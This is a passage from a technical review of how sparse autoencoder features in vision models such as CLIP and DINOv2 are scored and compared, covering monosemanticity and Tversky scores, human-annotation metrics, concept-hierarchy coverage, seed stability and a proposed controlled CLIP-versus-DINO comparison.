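$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koala pictures, 0.1 on a forest and 0 on a car. The koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the forest has a similarity of 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The weighted sum of the similarities is 0.72 + 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.746, and the weights add up to 0.98, so the score is 0.746 / 0.98 = 0.76.

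The preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. That version can't produce the reported scores near 1. A feature fully active on 100 of 50,000 images would score only 0.000004, even if those 100 images were identical. The code published by Pach and colleagues and the final version of the paper both divide by the sum of the weights.

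To check the score against human judgment, 71 people answered a total of 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 images that most activated one feature next to the 16 for another, and asked which set looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority chose the higher-scoring feature in 82.8% of cases (79.0% in the preprint). This share was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

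The overall figure depends on the choice of questions, because the researchers made small and large score differences about equally common. In practice, small differences are more common. In one SAE for CLIP, scores averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features typically differ by around 0.2. People agreed with the score only 66% to 71% of the time when the difference was between 0.1 and 0.3.

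### Where the score misleads

Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with the individual entries of CLIP's activation vectors, which they call neurons. The neurons all score about 0.01, while the best SAE features score above 0.8. The rescaling in step 2 probably explains much of this difference. Neurons can have negative activations, so their lowest value is an extreme one and a typical image ends up near the middle of the scale. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 parrot pictures and about 0.5 on 49,950 other images. Pairs of parrots then make up only about four millionths of the total weight, so the score is almost the same as the average similarity of all images, however reliably the neuron picks out parrots. SAE features avoid this problem because they are exactly 0 on most images. The score is therefore better for comparing SAE features with one another than with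 neurons.

The comparison also depends on whether it uses the best feature's score or the average across features. The table shows both for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final output, scored using DINOv2. Width is given relative to the length of the activation vector.

| Dictionary width | Best feature | Average feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4× | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 16× | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64× | 1.00 | 0.13 |

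The score of a model's best feature is a poor basis for ranking models, because a wider dictionary has more chances to contain one very high score, and a feature that is active on only two nearly identical photos can score close to 1. At 1× width, CLIP's best feature scored 0.82 and that of WebSSL, an image-only model, scored 0.79. At 4× width, WebSSL's best feature scored higher than CLIP's, at 0.92 compared with 0.89.

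Sparser SAEs get higher scores but describe less of the model. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 75%.

The score is also higher for narrow features than for broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's vectors for photos of plants and animals. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group of features, which has to capture broad properties, to 0.24 in the last. A feature for all mammals can be as coherent as one for koalas, but its images look less alike. If one model represented broad categories and another represented single species, the second would score higher even if their features were equally coherent.

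### How the judge affects the result

The formula compares every pair of images, which means about 1.25 billion comparisons for 50,000 images. *MonoLoss* (2026) describes a way to compute exactly the same score in a single pass, up to 1,200 times faster. A single pass is possible because the sum over pairs can be rewritten. If $u_n$ is the judge's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\, s_{nm} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n u_n\Big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\Big).$$

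The sum of the weights can be rewritten in the same way, so for a feature active on many images, the score nearly equals the squared length of the weighted average of the judge's vectors. *MonoLoss* also uses the score as a training objective. A high score is weaker evidence of clean features when the SAE was trained to achieve it.

The rewritten formula shows how the judge can inflate the score. If all the judge's vectors point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy, their average is long whatever the feature responds to. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between images. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. They then used each model to judge SAE features from all three. Scores were highest with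 CLIP as the judge, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3.

This makes comparisons unfair when each model judges its own features. In that setup, CLIP had the highest MonoSemanticity score in all 18 settings that Filus and Pokuciński tried. As an illustration with made-up scores, suppose a CLIP feature scores 0.60 with CLIP as the judge, and a DINOv3 feature scores 0.30 with DINOv3 as the judge. One way to correct for the baseline $\bar s$, the judge's average similarity, is

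$$\frac{\mathrm{MS}-\bar s}{1-\bar s}.$$

This gives (0.60 − 0.52)/0.48 ≈ 0.17 for CLIP and (0.30 − 0.07)/0.93 ≈ 0.25 for DINOv3, which reverses their order.

Real scores show a similar effect. Pach and colleagues scored the same CLIP features using both DINOv2 and CLIP. The last row below gives their average scores after the correction, with the neurons' scores as the baseline.

| | DINOv2 as judge | CLIP as judge |
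|---|---|---|
| CLIP's neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE features | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE features, corrected | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The correction removes most of the difference between the judges. Before correction, even score differences of the same size are not comparable between judges. When two features' scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with the ranking 66% of the time with DINOv2 as the judge and 81% of the time with CLIP.

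Researchers can also subtract the average vector from each of the judge's vectors before comparing images. The published code contains a disabled line that does this. Another precaution is to use the same judge for every model, as Pach and colleagues did in their main comparison.

Using the same judge for all models can still favor some kinds of features. For example, Stevens and colleagues found country-specific features in CLIP but not in DINOv2. One such feature might be active on images of streets, food and landscapes from one country. If DINOv2 is the judge and does not represent countries, it will rate these images as dissimilar and give the feature a low score, even if the feature responds consistently to that country. Repeating the comparison with several judges would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

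### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs no judge. It is based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of similarity, in which two things are similar if they have many features in common and few that differ. They compute it as follows:

1. Count a feature as active on a test image if its activation exceeds its average over the training images.
2. Describe each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of all features active on it.
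3. For the feature being scored, draw up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active.
4. Average the similarity of the two sets over these pairs:

$$\mathrm{TI}(B_n,B_m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m|+\alpha|B_n\setminus B_m|+\beta|B_m\setminus B_n|}.$$

The numerator counts the features active on both images, and the terms with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count those active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set both constants to 1, so the similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number active on at least one image.

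Suppose the SAE features active on one bird picture are "wings", "beak" and "sky", and those active on another are "wings", "beak" and "branch". The pictures share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. An airplane picture with "wings", "metal" and "runway" shares one of five features with either bird picture, for a similarity of 0.2. A "wings" feature that is active on both birds and airplanes therefore scores lower than one that is active only on birds.

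The comparison covered 18 settings: two types of SAE, each at three sparsity levels and three dictionary widths. CLIP had the highest Tversky score in 13 settings and BLIP2 in the other five. The models differed less in Tversky score than in MonoSemanticity score. The two scores ranked DINOv3's features similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 settings. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

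Filus and Pokuciński tested which score better predicts the effect of removing features. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features, removed the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows how strongly each SAE's average score correlated with the drop in accuracy after four features were removed.

| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
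|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The Tversky score did better than the MonoSemanticity score for CLIP, as expected if anisotropy distorts the MonoSemanticity score. But it did worse for BLIP2, which is also fairly anisotropic. Each correlation compares SAEs for one model, so none shows that a given score means the same for CLIP as for DINOv3. Sparsity may explain part of the correlations, since sparser SAEs tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops when the researchers removed only a few features.

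The main weakness of the Tversky score is that a feature's score depends on the other features of the same SAE. Suppose the SAE in the bird example splits "beak" into three features that are always active together. The two birds then share four of six features, and their similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The score for "wings" goes up although its own responses haven't changed. If SAEs split features more in CLIP than in DINOv3, CLIP will seem more monosemantic.

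Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for misleading overlaps by measuring how much the model's own vectors vary among the images that activate a feature. This check brings back the dependence on the model's geometry that the Tversky score was meant to avoid. It also assumes that the images for a clean feature have other things in common. A feature that responds consistently to the color red could still do poorly on it, because red cars, apples and dresses share little else.

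### Human annotations

Human labels provide a standard that depends on neither a judge model nor the SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses CUB, a set of bird photos labeled with 312 attributes such as a striped breast, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of objects.

For each attribute, they looked for features that are active on the images with that label and inactive on the others. They measured the match by the $F_1$ score:

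$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of activated images that have the label, and the recall $R$ is the share of labeled images that are activated. An SAE may split an attribute among several features, so Klotz and colleagues allowed small groups:

1. Choose the feature whose active images best match the labeled ones.
2. Set aside the labeled images that it covers.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining labeled images.
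4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's $F_1$ score, or when the group has three features.

Suppose ten images show a striped belly. One feature is active on six of them and on no other images, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its $F_1$ score is 0.75. A second feature is active on the other four and on one unrelated image. Together, the two features have a precision of 10/11 and a recall of 1, which raises the $F_1$ score to 0.95.

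The average over all $A$ attributes is the MATCHScore:

$$\mathrm{MATCHScore}=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}F_1\Big(y_a,\;\bigvee_{l\in S_a} z_l\Big).$$

Here $y_a$ lists which images have attribute $a$, $z_l$ lists the images on which feature $l$ is active, and $S_a$ is the chosen group of features. The symbol $\bigvee$ means that the group counts as active if at least one of its features is. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

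A feature can match a label without representing it. For the COCO label "sports ball", they found a feature whose top images all had to do with tennis, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, they used an image editor to create pairs of pictures that differ in only one property. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds in which one attribute had been replaced with another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which an object had been removed. Their second measure, the TAPAScore, is

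$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity, counted as 0 or 1, of the features matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one in 100 pictures. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pictures and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. Those for "solid" switch off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.85. The maximum is 2 for the birds but only 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so the two datasets' scores are not directly comparable.

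Klotz and colleagues then tested whether several scores could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. The MATCHScore was clearly lower for the latter two, and the TAPAScore was almost zero. The average MonoSemanticity score changed little, though they note that the score was designed to rate single features, not a whole SAE. A high average therefore need not reflect anything the SAE has learned, which is a reason not to use it to compare models.

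The choice of score also affects which dictionary size looks best. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the MATCHScore rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. It fell less sharply for DINOv2. Comparing the models at a single large size could therefore favor DINOv2 on the TAPAScore even if CLIP did as well or better at a smaller size.

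For birds, the best MATCHScores were slightly higher with DINOv2 than with CLIP for two types of SAE and lower for the other two. Allowing groups helped more with DINOv2 than with CLIP, which suggests that DINOv2's SAEs spread the bird attributes over more features. But the CLIP model was a ViT-L and the DINOv2 model a much smaller ViT-S, so the difference may come from model size.

These scores cover only what people have labeled. A feature for lighting or camera angle doesn't raise a model's score, because neither dataset has such labels. Errors in the labels also lower the scores. For example, the top images for "striped breast" all showed stripes, but one lacked the label. Rare attributes can score poorly too. None of the top images for purple underparts showed the attribute, probably because the SAE was trained on too few examples.

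### Coverage of a concept hierarchy

Researchers can also check whether features correspond to broader categories such as "whale" or "woodwind instrument". ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used it to define ontological coverage. If a feature $k$ is active on a set $C_k$ of classes, they find the smallest category $h_k$ that contains all of them and compute

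$$\mathrm{Coverage}(C_k)=\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|},$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of ImageNet classes in that category. A feature active on two of the four classes in a category has a coverage of 0.5.

They trained SAEs on the class token in all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model.

| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
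| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The SAEs had eight times as many candidates as the original model, but this doesn't explain the difference. If the original units had exceeded 0.99 at the same rate as the SAE features, about 60 of them would have done so. Still, only about one SAE feature in a thousand exceeded 0.99.

A high coverage is not always informative, because a feature active on a single class has a coverage of 1, and so does one active on all 1,000 classes. Olson and colleagues therefore also report the height, which is the average number of steps in the hierarchy from the feature's classes up to $h_k$. The height is 0 for a single class and larger for broader categories. Layer 36 had 90 features that were active on more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, warships, and sharks and rays.

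Coverage can also be misleadingly low. If a feature for two kinds of whale is also active on one kind of car, the smallest category containing all three may include most of ImageNet, and coverage falls from 1 to nearly 0. The MonoSemanticity score would fall much less if the feature were only weakly active on cars.

The hierarchy is the same for every model, so coverage could be used to compare DINOv2 with CLIP without a judge model. But coverage counts only features that represent the kinds of things in ImageNet, not those that represent a color, a texture or a country. It may also be biased toward models whose training data resembles ImageNet, as part of DINOv2's does.

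### Choosing a score

Some scores describe a whole dictionary instead of single features. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* defines two of them. The first is the share of variance that the dictionary explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A-\bar A\rVert_F^2},$$

where $A$ contains the model's activations, $\bar A$ their average, $Z$ the feature activations and $D$ the dictionary. The second, stability, measures how closely two dictionaries for the same model agree after the best possible pairing of their features. The institute also defines a score for single features, energy, which is a feature's average activation. Energy depends on the scale of the model's vectors, so researchers have to rescale them before comparing models.

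Explained variance helps to interpret the other scores. In Filus and Pokuciński's tests with 64 active features and the narrowest dictionaries, TopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance for CLIP but only 72% for DINOv3. The features they scored therefore left out more of DINOv3 than of CLIP.

| Score | What it needs | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | a judge model | SAE features of different models, with the same judge and similar SAEs |
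| Tversky score | the SAE's activations | SAEs for one model; different models only roughly |
| MATCHScore | images labeled by people and an untrained SAE | how well different models' features match the labeled properties |
| TAPAScore | labeled images and pairs that differ in one property | how different models' features respond to the same edits |
| Ontological coverage | class labels and a hierarchy | how well different models' features match categories of objects |
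| Firing entropy and co-fire proportion | a joint dictionary | how widely models share a feature, but not how clean it is |
| Explained variance | activations and their reconstructions | how completely each SAE describes its own model |
| Stability | two dictionaries for each model | how reproducible each model's features are |

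## What must be held equal when two models are compared?

If CLIP has a feature that DINOv2 lacks, it may be because CLIP learned from captions. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the method used to extract the features can itself create differences. Researchers can isolate the effect of captions by training models that differ only in whether they learn from captions. To rule out differences caused by the method, they have to apply the same measurements to both models and check how much the results vary when the model stays the same.

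### How CLIP and DINOv2 differ

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CLIP and its variants often learn from datasets about 100 times larger than DINO's. DINOv2 narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The table takes its CLIP figure from that paper and its figures for the largest DINOv2 model and a SigLIP model from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

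| Model | Collection | Images processed in training, with repeats | Resolution in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | 12.8 billion | 224 or 336 |
| SigLIP | WebLI | 45 billion | 224 or 384 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million selected images | 1.9 billion | 518 |

CLIP processed almost seven times as many images as DINOv2. Resolution matters because it determines how much of a scene one patch covers. With 14-pixel patches, a 518-pixel image has 1,369 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. A feature could seem to represent smaller details in DINOv2 just because each patch covers less of the scene. Model size often differs too, as it did in Klotz and colleagues' comparison of bird features.

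### Training both kinds of model on the same images

Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP and a DINO model from scratch, using the same architecture (ViT-B/16), on the same 10 million web images for the same number of passes. Only CLIP received the images' captions. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's output.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
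| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

They concluded that captions help a model make fine distinctions. This holds for cars and birds but not for flowers, so the benefit may depend on what the captions mention.

They also looked for pairs of images with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that scored high only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or written text, while pairs that scored high only in DINO tended to share colors or style. Anisotropy can affect how many pairs pass these fixed thresholds, but it doesn't easily explain why the two sets differ in content. When they connected each model to a language model, the CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 40.0% for the DINO version. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average over all questions only from 41.4%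 to 40.8%.

The experiment used only ten million images, a fortieth of CLIP's original collection. The official models reach 79.5% and 76.1% on ImageNet. The amount of computation may also differ, because DINO processes several crops of each image per pass.

Fan and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training CLIP models and image-only models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same two billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data. The image-only models, called Web-DINO, were trained with DINOv2's method. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that these images, unlike DINOv2's training images, were not retrieved for their similarity to benchmark images. On 16 sets of questions about images, CLIP's scores largely stopped improving at 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept rising and had a higher average than CLIP's from 5 billion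 parameters.

CLIP's advantage in reading text depended on the choice of training images. Fan and colleagues trained more Web-DINO models on only the images that contained text, repeating them so that every model still processed two billion images in total. The table shows the scores of models with 2 billion parameters.

| Model | Training images | All questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
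| CLIP | all | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | all | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | the 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

A model can therefore learn to read text in images without captions. If DINOv2 lacks features for written words, its training images may have contained too little writing. The table doesn't rule out that captions also help with reading, because Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images, and doing so might have improved its score too.

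Image-only training methods also differ from each other. Masked autoencoders trained on the same two billion images as Web-DINO were better at reading text and charts but worse at other questions. A result for DINOv2 may therefore not hold for image-only models in general.

Both studies measured what the models can do, but models with equal scores can still have different features. Someone would still have to extract and compare the features of these matched models.

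### Changing only the architecture

OpenAI's CLIP models allow a comparison between architectures, because Radford and colleagues trained both ResNets and ViTs on the same 400 million image-text pairs with the same loss. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many late heads in a CLIP ViT specialize in properties such as color or location. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* reports labels for heads in a CLIP ResNet, but these look incoherent. For example, one head's labels are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", and another's are "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery".

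The ViT's architecture may not be the only reason its heads looked cleaner, because the measurements also differed. The ResNet's labels came from a list of common words, while the ViT's came from sentences written to describe images. The ResNet also has attention heads only in its final pooling layer, so each head carries more of the output. A fair test would at least use the same candidate descriptions for both models.

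### Layers, images and scale

The same layer number can correspond to different stages of processing in different models. *Beyond Semantics*, which compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for several 12-layer models, uses layer 12 for CLIP and SigLIP 2, layer 11 for DINOv2 and layer 9 for DeiT III. Using layer 11 for all of them would not necessarily be fairer, because label-trained models spread their direct effects over more layers. Comparing several layers of one model with several layers of the other is safer, so that a feature doesn't count as missing when it appears at a different depth.

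Both models also need to receive the same part of each picture. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, DINOv2 receives only the center of the picture, while SigLIP receives the whole picture squeezed into a square. This is harmless in that study because it compares each model only with itself. In a comparison between the two models, an object near the edge could activate a SigLIP feature but be missing from DINOv2's input.

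The choice of images can favor one model. Most ImageNet images show a single object, while about half of MetaCLIP's contain text, so an SAE trained on ImageNet has few examples from which to learn CLIP's features for written words. Repeating the comparison on a different dataset would reveal such effects.

The scale of the activations affects how sparse an SAE becomes. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the squared reconstruction error grows a hundredfold but the penalty on feature activations only tenfold. The same penalty setting is then ten times weaker relative to the error, so more features stay active. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each model's average activation vector and dividing all its entries by a single number, chosen so that both models' activations have the same scale.

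Subtracting the average also reduces anisotropy, which can make unrelated directions look similar. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped DINOv2's activations into clusters and found that the average cosine similarity between the clusters' centers fell from 0.298 to almost zero after they subtracted the average vector.

### Local and global features

Some patch tokens carry little information about their own patch. In large ViTs, a few patches, often in plain background areas, develop very long vectors that contain information about the whole image. Researchers call them outlier tokens. *Beyond Semantics* introduces the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) to distinguish features tied to one place in the image from features that depend on the wider context:

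1. Take the five images that activate a feature most.
2. Cut two overlapping crops from each image, shifted by one patch both horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels, but their surroundings and their positions in the crop differ.
3. Record where the feature is active in the overlap, and rescale each of the two maps so that its values sum to one.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the maps, which is how far the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. Divide it by the diagonal of the overlap and average over the images:

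$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big).$$

Here $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the two maps of feature $j$ for image $m$, and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap. Suppose a feature is active on a single patch in each crop of a 14 × 14 grid. The overlap measures 13 × 13 patches, so $D$ is 18.4. If the activation stays on the dog's ear in both crops, the distance is 0. If it moves three patches to the right and four down, the distance is 5 and the score for that image is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

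In CLIP ViT-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 features counted as global because they scored above 0.14. Global features were about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on ordinary ones, while local features were about three times as active on ordinary tokens as on outlier ones. Removing the local features lowered the model's score for labeling image regions from 25.9 to 11.7, but removing the global ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III showed a similar split.

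This creates a problem for methods that match features patch by patch, such as Rosetta neurons and universal SAEs. Suppose CLIP and DINOv2 both have a feature for indoor scenes, but CLIP's activates on an outlier token in the top left corner and DINOv2's on one at the bottom. The features never activate on the same patch, so these methods would treat them as unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by matching local features patch by patch and global features by their average activation over each image. They should also not compare one model's class token with another's patch tokens, since the class token summarizes the whole image.

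The share of global features isn't a good basis for ranking models. It was 15% for CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels and 32% for the 336-pixel version, but the two figures used different thresholds (0.20 and 0.13, respectively).

### Why equal sparsity does not give equal reconstruction

Suppose every patch activates 30 equally strong features in one model and 60 in another, all at right angles to one another. An SAE limited to 30 active features per patch can reconstruct the first model's activations perfectly but captures only half the variance of the second's. Raising the limit to 60 would allow perfect reconstruction of both, but the first model's SAE could then activate 30 more features than necessary, and these might split or duplicate others.

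The SAEs in *Beyond Semantics* illustrate the problem. For the four Base-size models below, each SAE has 24,576 features, about 30 of which are active per patch.

| Model | Layer | Variance left unexplained | Cosine similarity to the original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.948 |
| DINOv2 | 11 | 3.9% | 0.911 |
| CLIP | 12 | 9.9% | 0.923 |
| DeiT III | 9 | 21.5% | 0.900 |

The SAE explains much more of the variance in DINOv2 than in CLIP, but its reconstructions have slightly higher cosine similarity for CLIP. Outlier tokens may explain this discrepancy, because their long vectors dominate the variance and the SAE reconstructs them almost perfectly. Suppose 99 ordinary patches each have a variance of 1 and an error of 0.2, and one outlier has a variance of 400 and an error of 0.4. The SAE then leaves only 20.2/499 = 4% of the total variance unexplained, although it leaves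 20% unexplained for every ordinary patch.

Researchers should measure reconstruction separately for ordinary and outlier tokens. Because they can't match the models on sparsity and reconstruction at the same time, they should train sparse autoencoders at several sparsity levels and check whether a difference between the models persists both at equal sparsity and at equal reconstruction.

Models of different sizes also get dictionaries of different widths if each width is set to the same multiple of the activation vector's length. At 32 times that length, a ViT-B has 24,576 features and a ViT-L has 32,768, so the larger model has more features available for matching.

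### How much SAEs differ between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs for the same language model on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

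The share of one SAE's features that appeared in no other run fell slowly as more runs were added, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs for Pythia. Wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still be missing from another run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a higher figure for GPT-2. Across 96 SAEs, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. However, the dictionary was smaller, and the criterion was weaker because only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones mattered much less for reconstruction, and together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Unstable features therefore often reflect different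 ways of dividing up the same information.

SAEs for vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) paired the features of different runs on DINOv2 and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical. The paper's proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. In practice, 32,000 cluster centers replace the full set of vectors. The relaxed version in the table also allows small deviations from these averages.

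| SAE for DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Brzozowski and Chung showed that this remedy is stable largely because its runs share a starting point. Every archetypal run begins with the same cluster centers as its dictionary, while ordinary SAEs begin with different random directions. In their test on DINOv2, the average cosine distance between runs (0 means identical) was 0.43 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.24 for archetypal ones. It fell to 0.07 when ordinary TopK SAEs also started from the cluster centers. In a language model, archetypal SAEs with different starting points converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The vision test used only pictures of rabbits, but the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on the choice of pictures,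 because two runs that start out identical can't show whether the data would have led them to the same features.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with an optimization that finds the best feature activations for each input separately. Across two vision and two language models, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Methods that were more consistent between seeds also tended to recover more of the true features, which supports using this consistency as a quality check.

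Two features can have similar directions but different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests matched features by removing each one and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first change.

| Model | Layer | Dictionary width | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
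| DINOv2 | 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2 | 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP | 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

None of the pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when the matches were shuffled. DINOv2 and SigLIP were almost equally reproducible at the same layer and width, but changing the layer or the width changed reproducibility by about 30 points. Someone who compared DINOv2 at layer 6 with SigLIP at layer 11 could easily have mistaken the effect of depth for a difference between the models.

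A difference between two models therefore counts only if it exceeds the difference between runs.

### A worked comparison

The CLIP and DINO models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 10 million images are a good pair for testing whether captions give a model features it would otherwise lack. The test could work as follows:

1. Show both models the same crops of the same 224-pixel images, from two collections, one of them rich in written text. Record the patch tokens after layers 6, 9 and 11, subtract each model's average and divide by one common number.
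2. For each model and layer, train five TopK SAEs with 6,144 features, each with its own random starting weights and data order. Repeat this at several sparsity levels.
3. Keep the features of the first CLIP SAE that have a close match in the second and third. This removes features that depend on the run.
4. For each remaining feature, find the most correlated feature in another SAE using half of the test images, then measure the correlation on the other half. Match local features by patch and global features by image.
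5. Count the share of features whose correlation is at least 0.5, and repeat the whole procedure starting from DINO's features.

The models differ only in their use of captions and the training method that goes with it. The baselines are reference points for interpreting the resulting share. The figures in the table are made up.

| Where the matches come from | Share of CLIP features with a match | What the baseline shows |
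|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth SAE on the same CLIP | 80% | variation between SAE runs |
| SAE on a second CLIP, trained from new starting weights | 65% | variation between training runs of the model |
| SAE on DINO | 45% | the comparison of interest |
| SAE on an untrained ViT-B/16 | 10% | matches that come from the images and architecture alone |
| SAE on DINO with random directions | 5% | matches by chance |

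The second CLIP matters because changing the SAE seed shows only how unstable the SAE is, and two CLIP models with different starting weights may themselves learn somewhat different features. Liu and colleagues trained their models on four GPUs over three days, so training a second model is practical. The untrained network is a useful control because SAEs trained on random networks can also yield features with plausible descriptions, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* notes.

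In this example, the second CLIP matches 65% of the features and DINO matches 45%, so the difference to explain is 20 points, not the 55 points by which DINO falls short of a perfect match. The difference would count as real if it exceeded a margin set in advance, such as ten points, and appeared for all seeds, at equal sparsity and at equal reconstruction. If the second CLIP had matched only 48% of the features, the three-point difference would not be evidence that captions have an effect.

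Features without a match need one more check, because DINO's SAE may have divided the same information differently. Researchers can try to predict each of these features from DINO's full activations with a linear map, as RSVC does. If this fails for DINO but succeeds for the second CLIP, DINO probably doesn't represent the feature linearly.

The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that CLIP's unmatched features should often concern car models and written text, and that removing them should make CLIP worse at identifying car models and reading text. The researchers could then repeat the comparison with Web-DINO and MetaCLIP, which both learned from the same, much larger collection. If both models had features for written text, learning those features would not require captions.

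## How much do different vision models share?

How much vision models share depends on the measure. DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT share enough information that features from one model can partly reconstruct the activations of another. Capable vision models also tend to represent the same pairs of images as similar. But as models grow, a smaller share of their neurons has a counterpart in another model.

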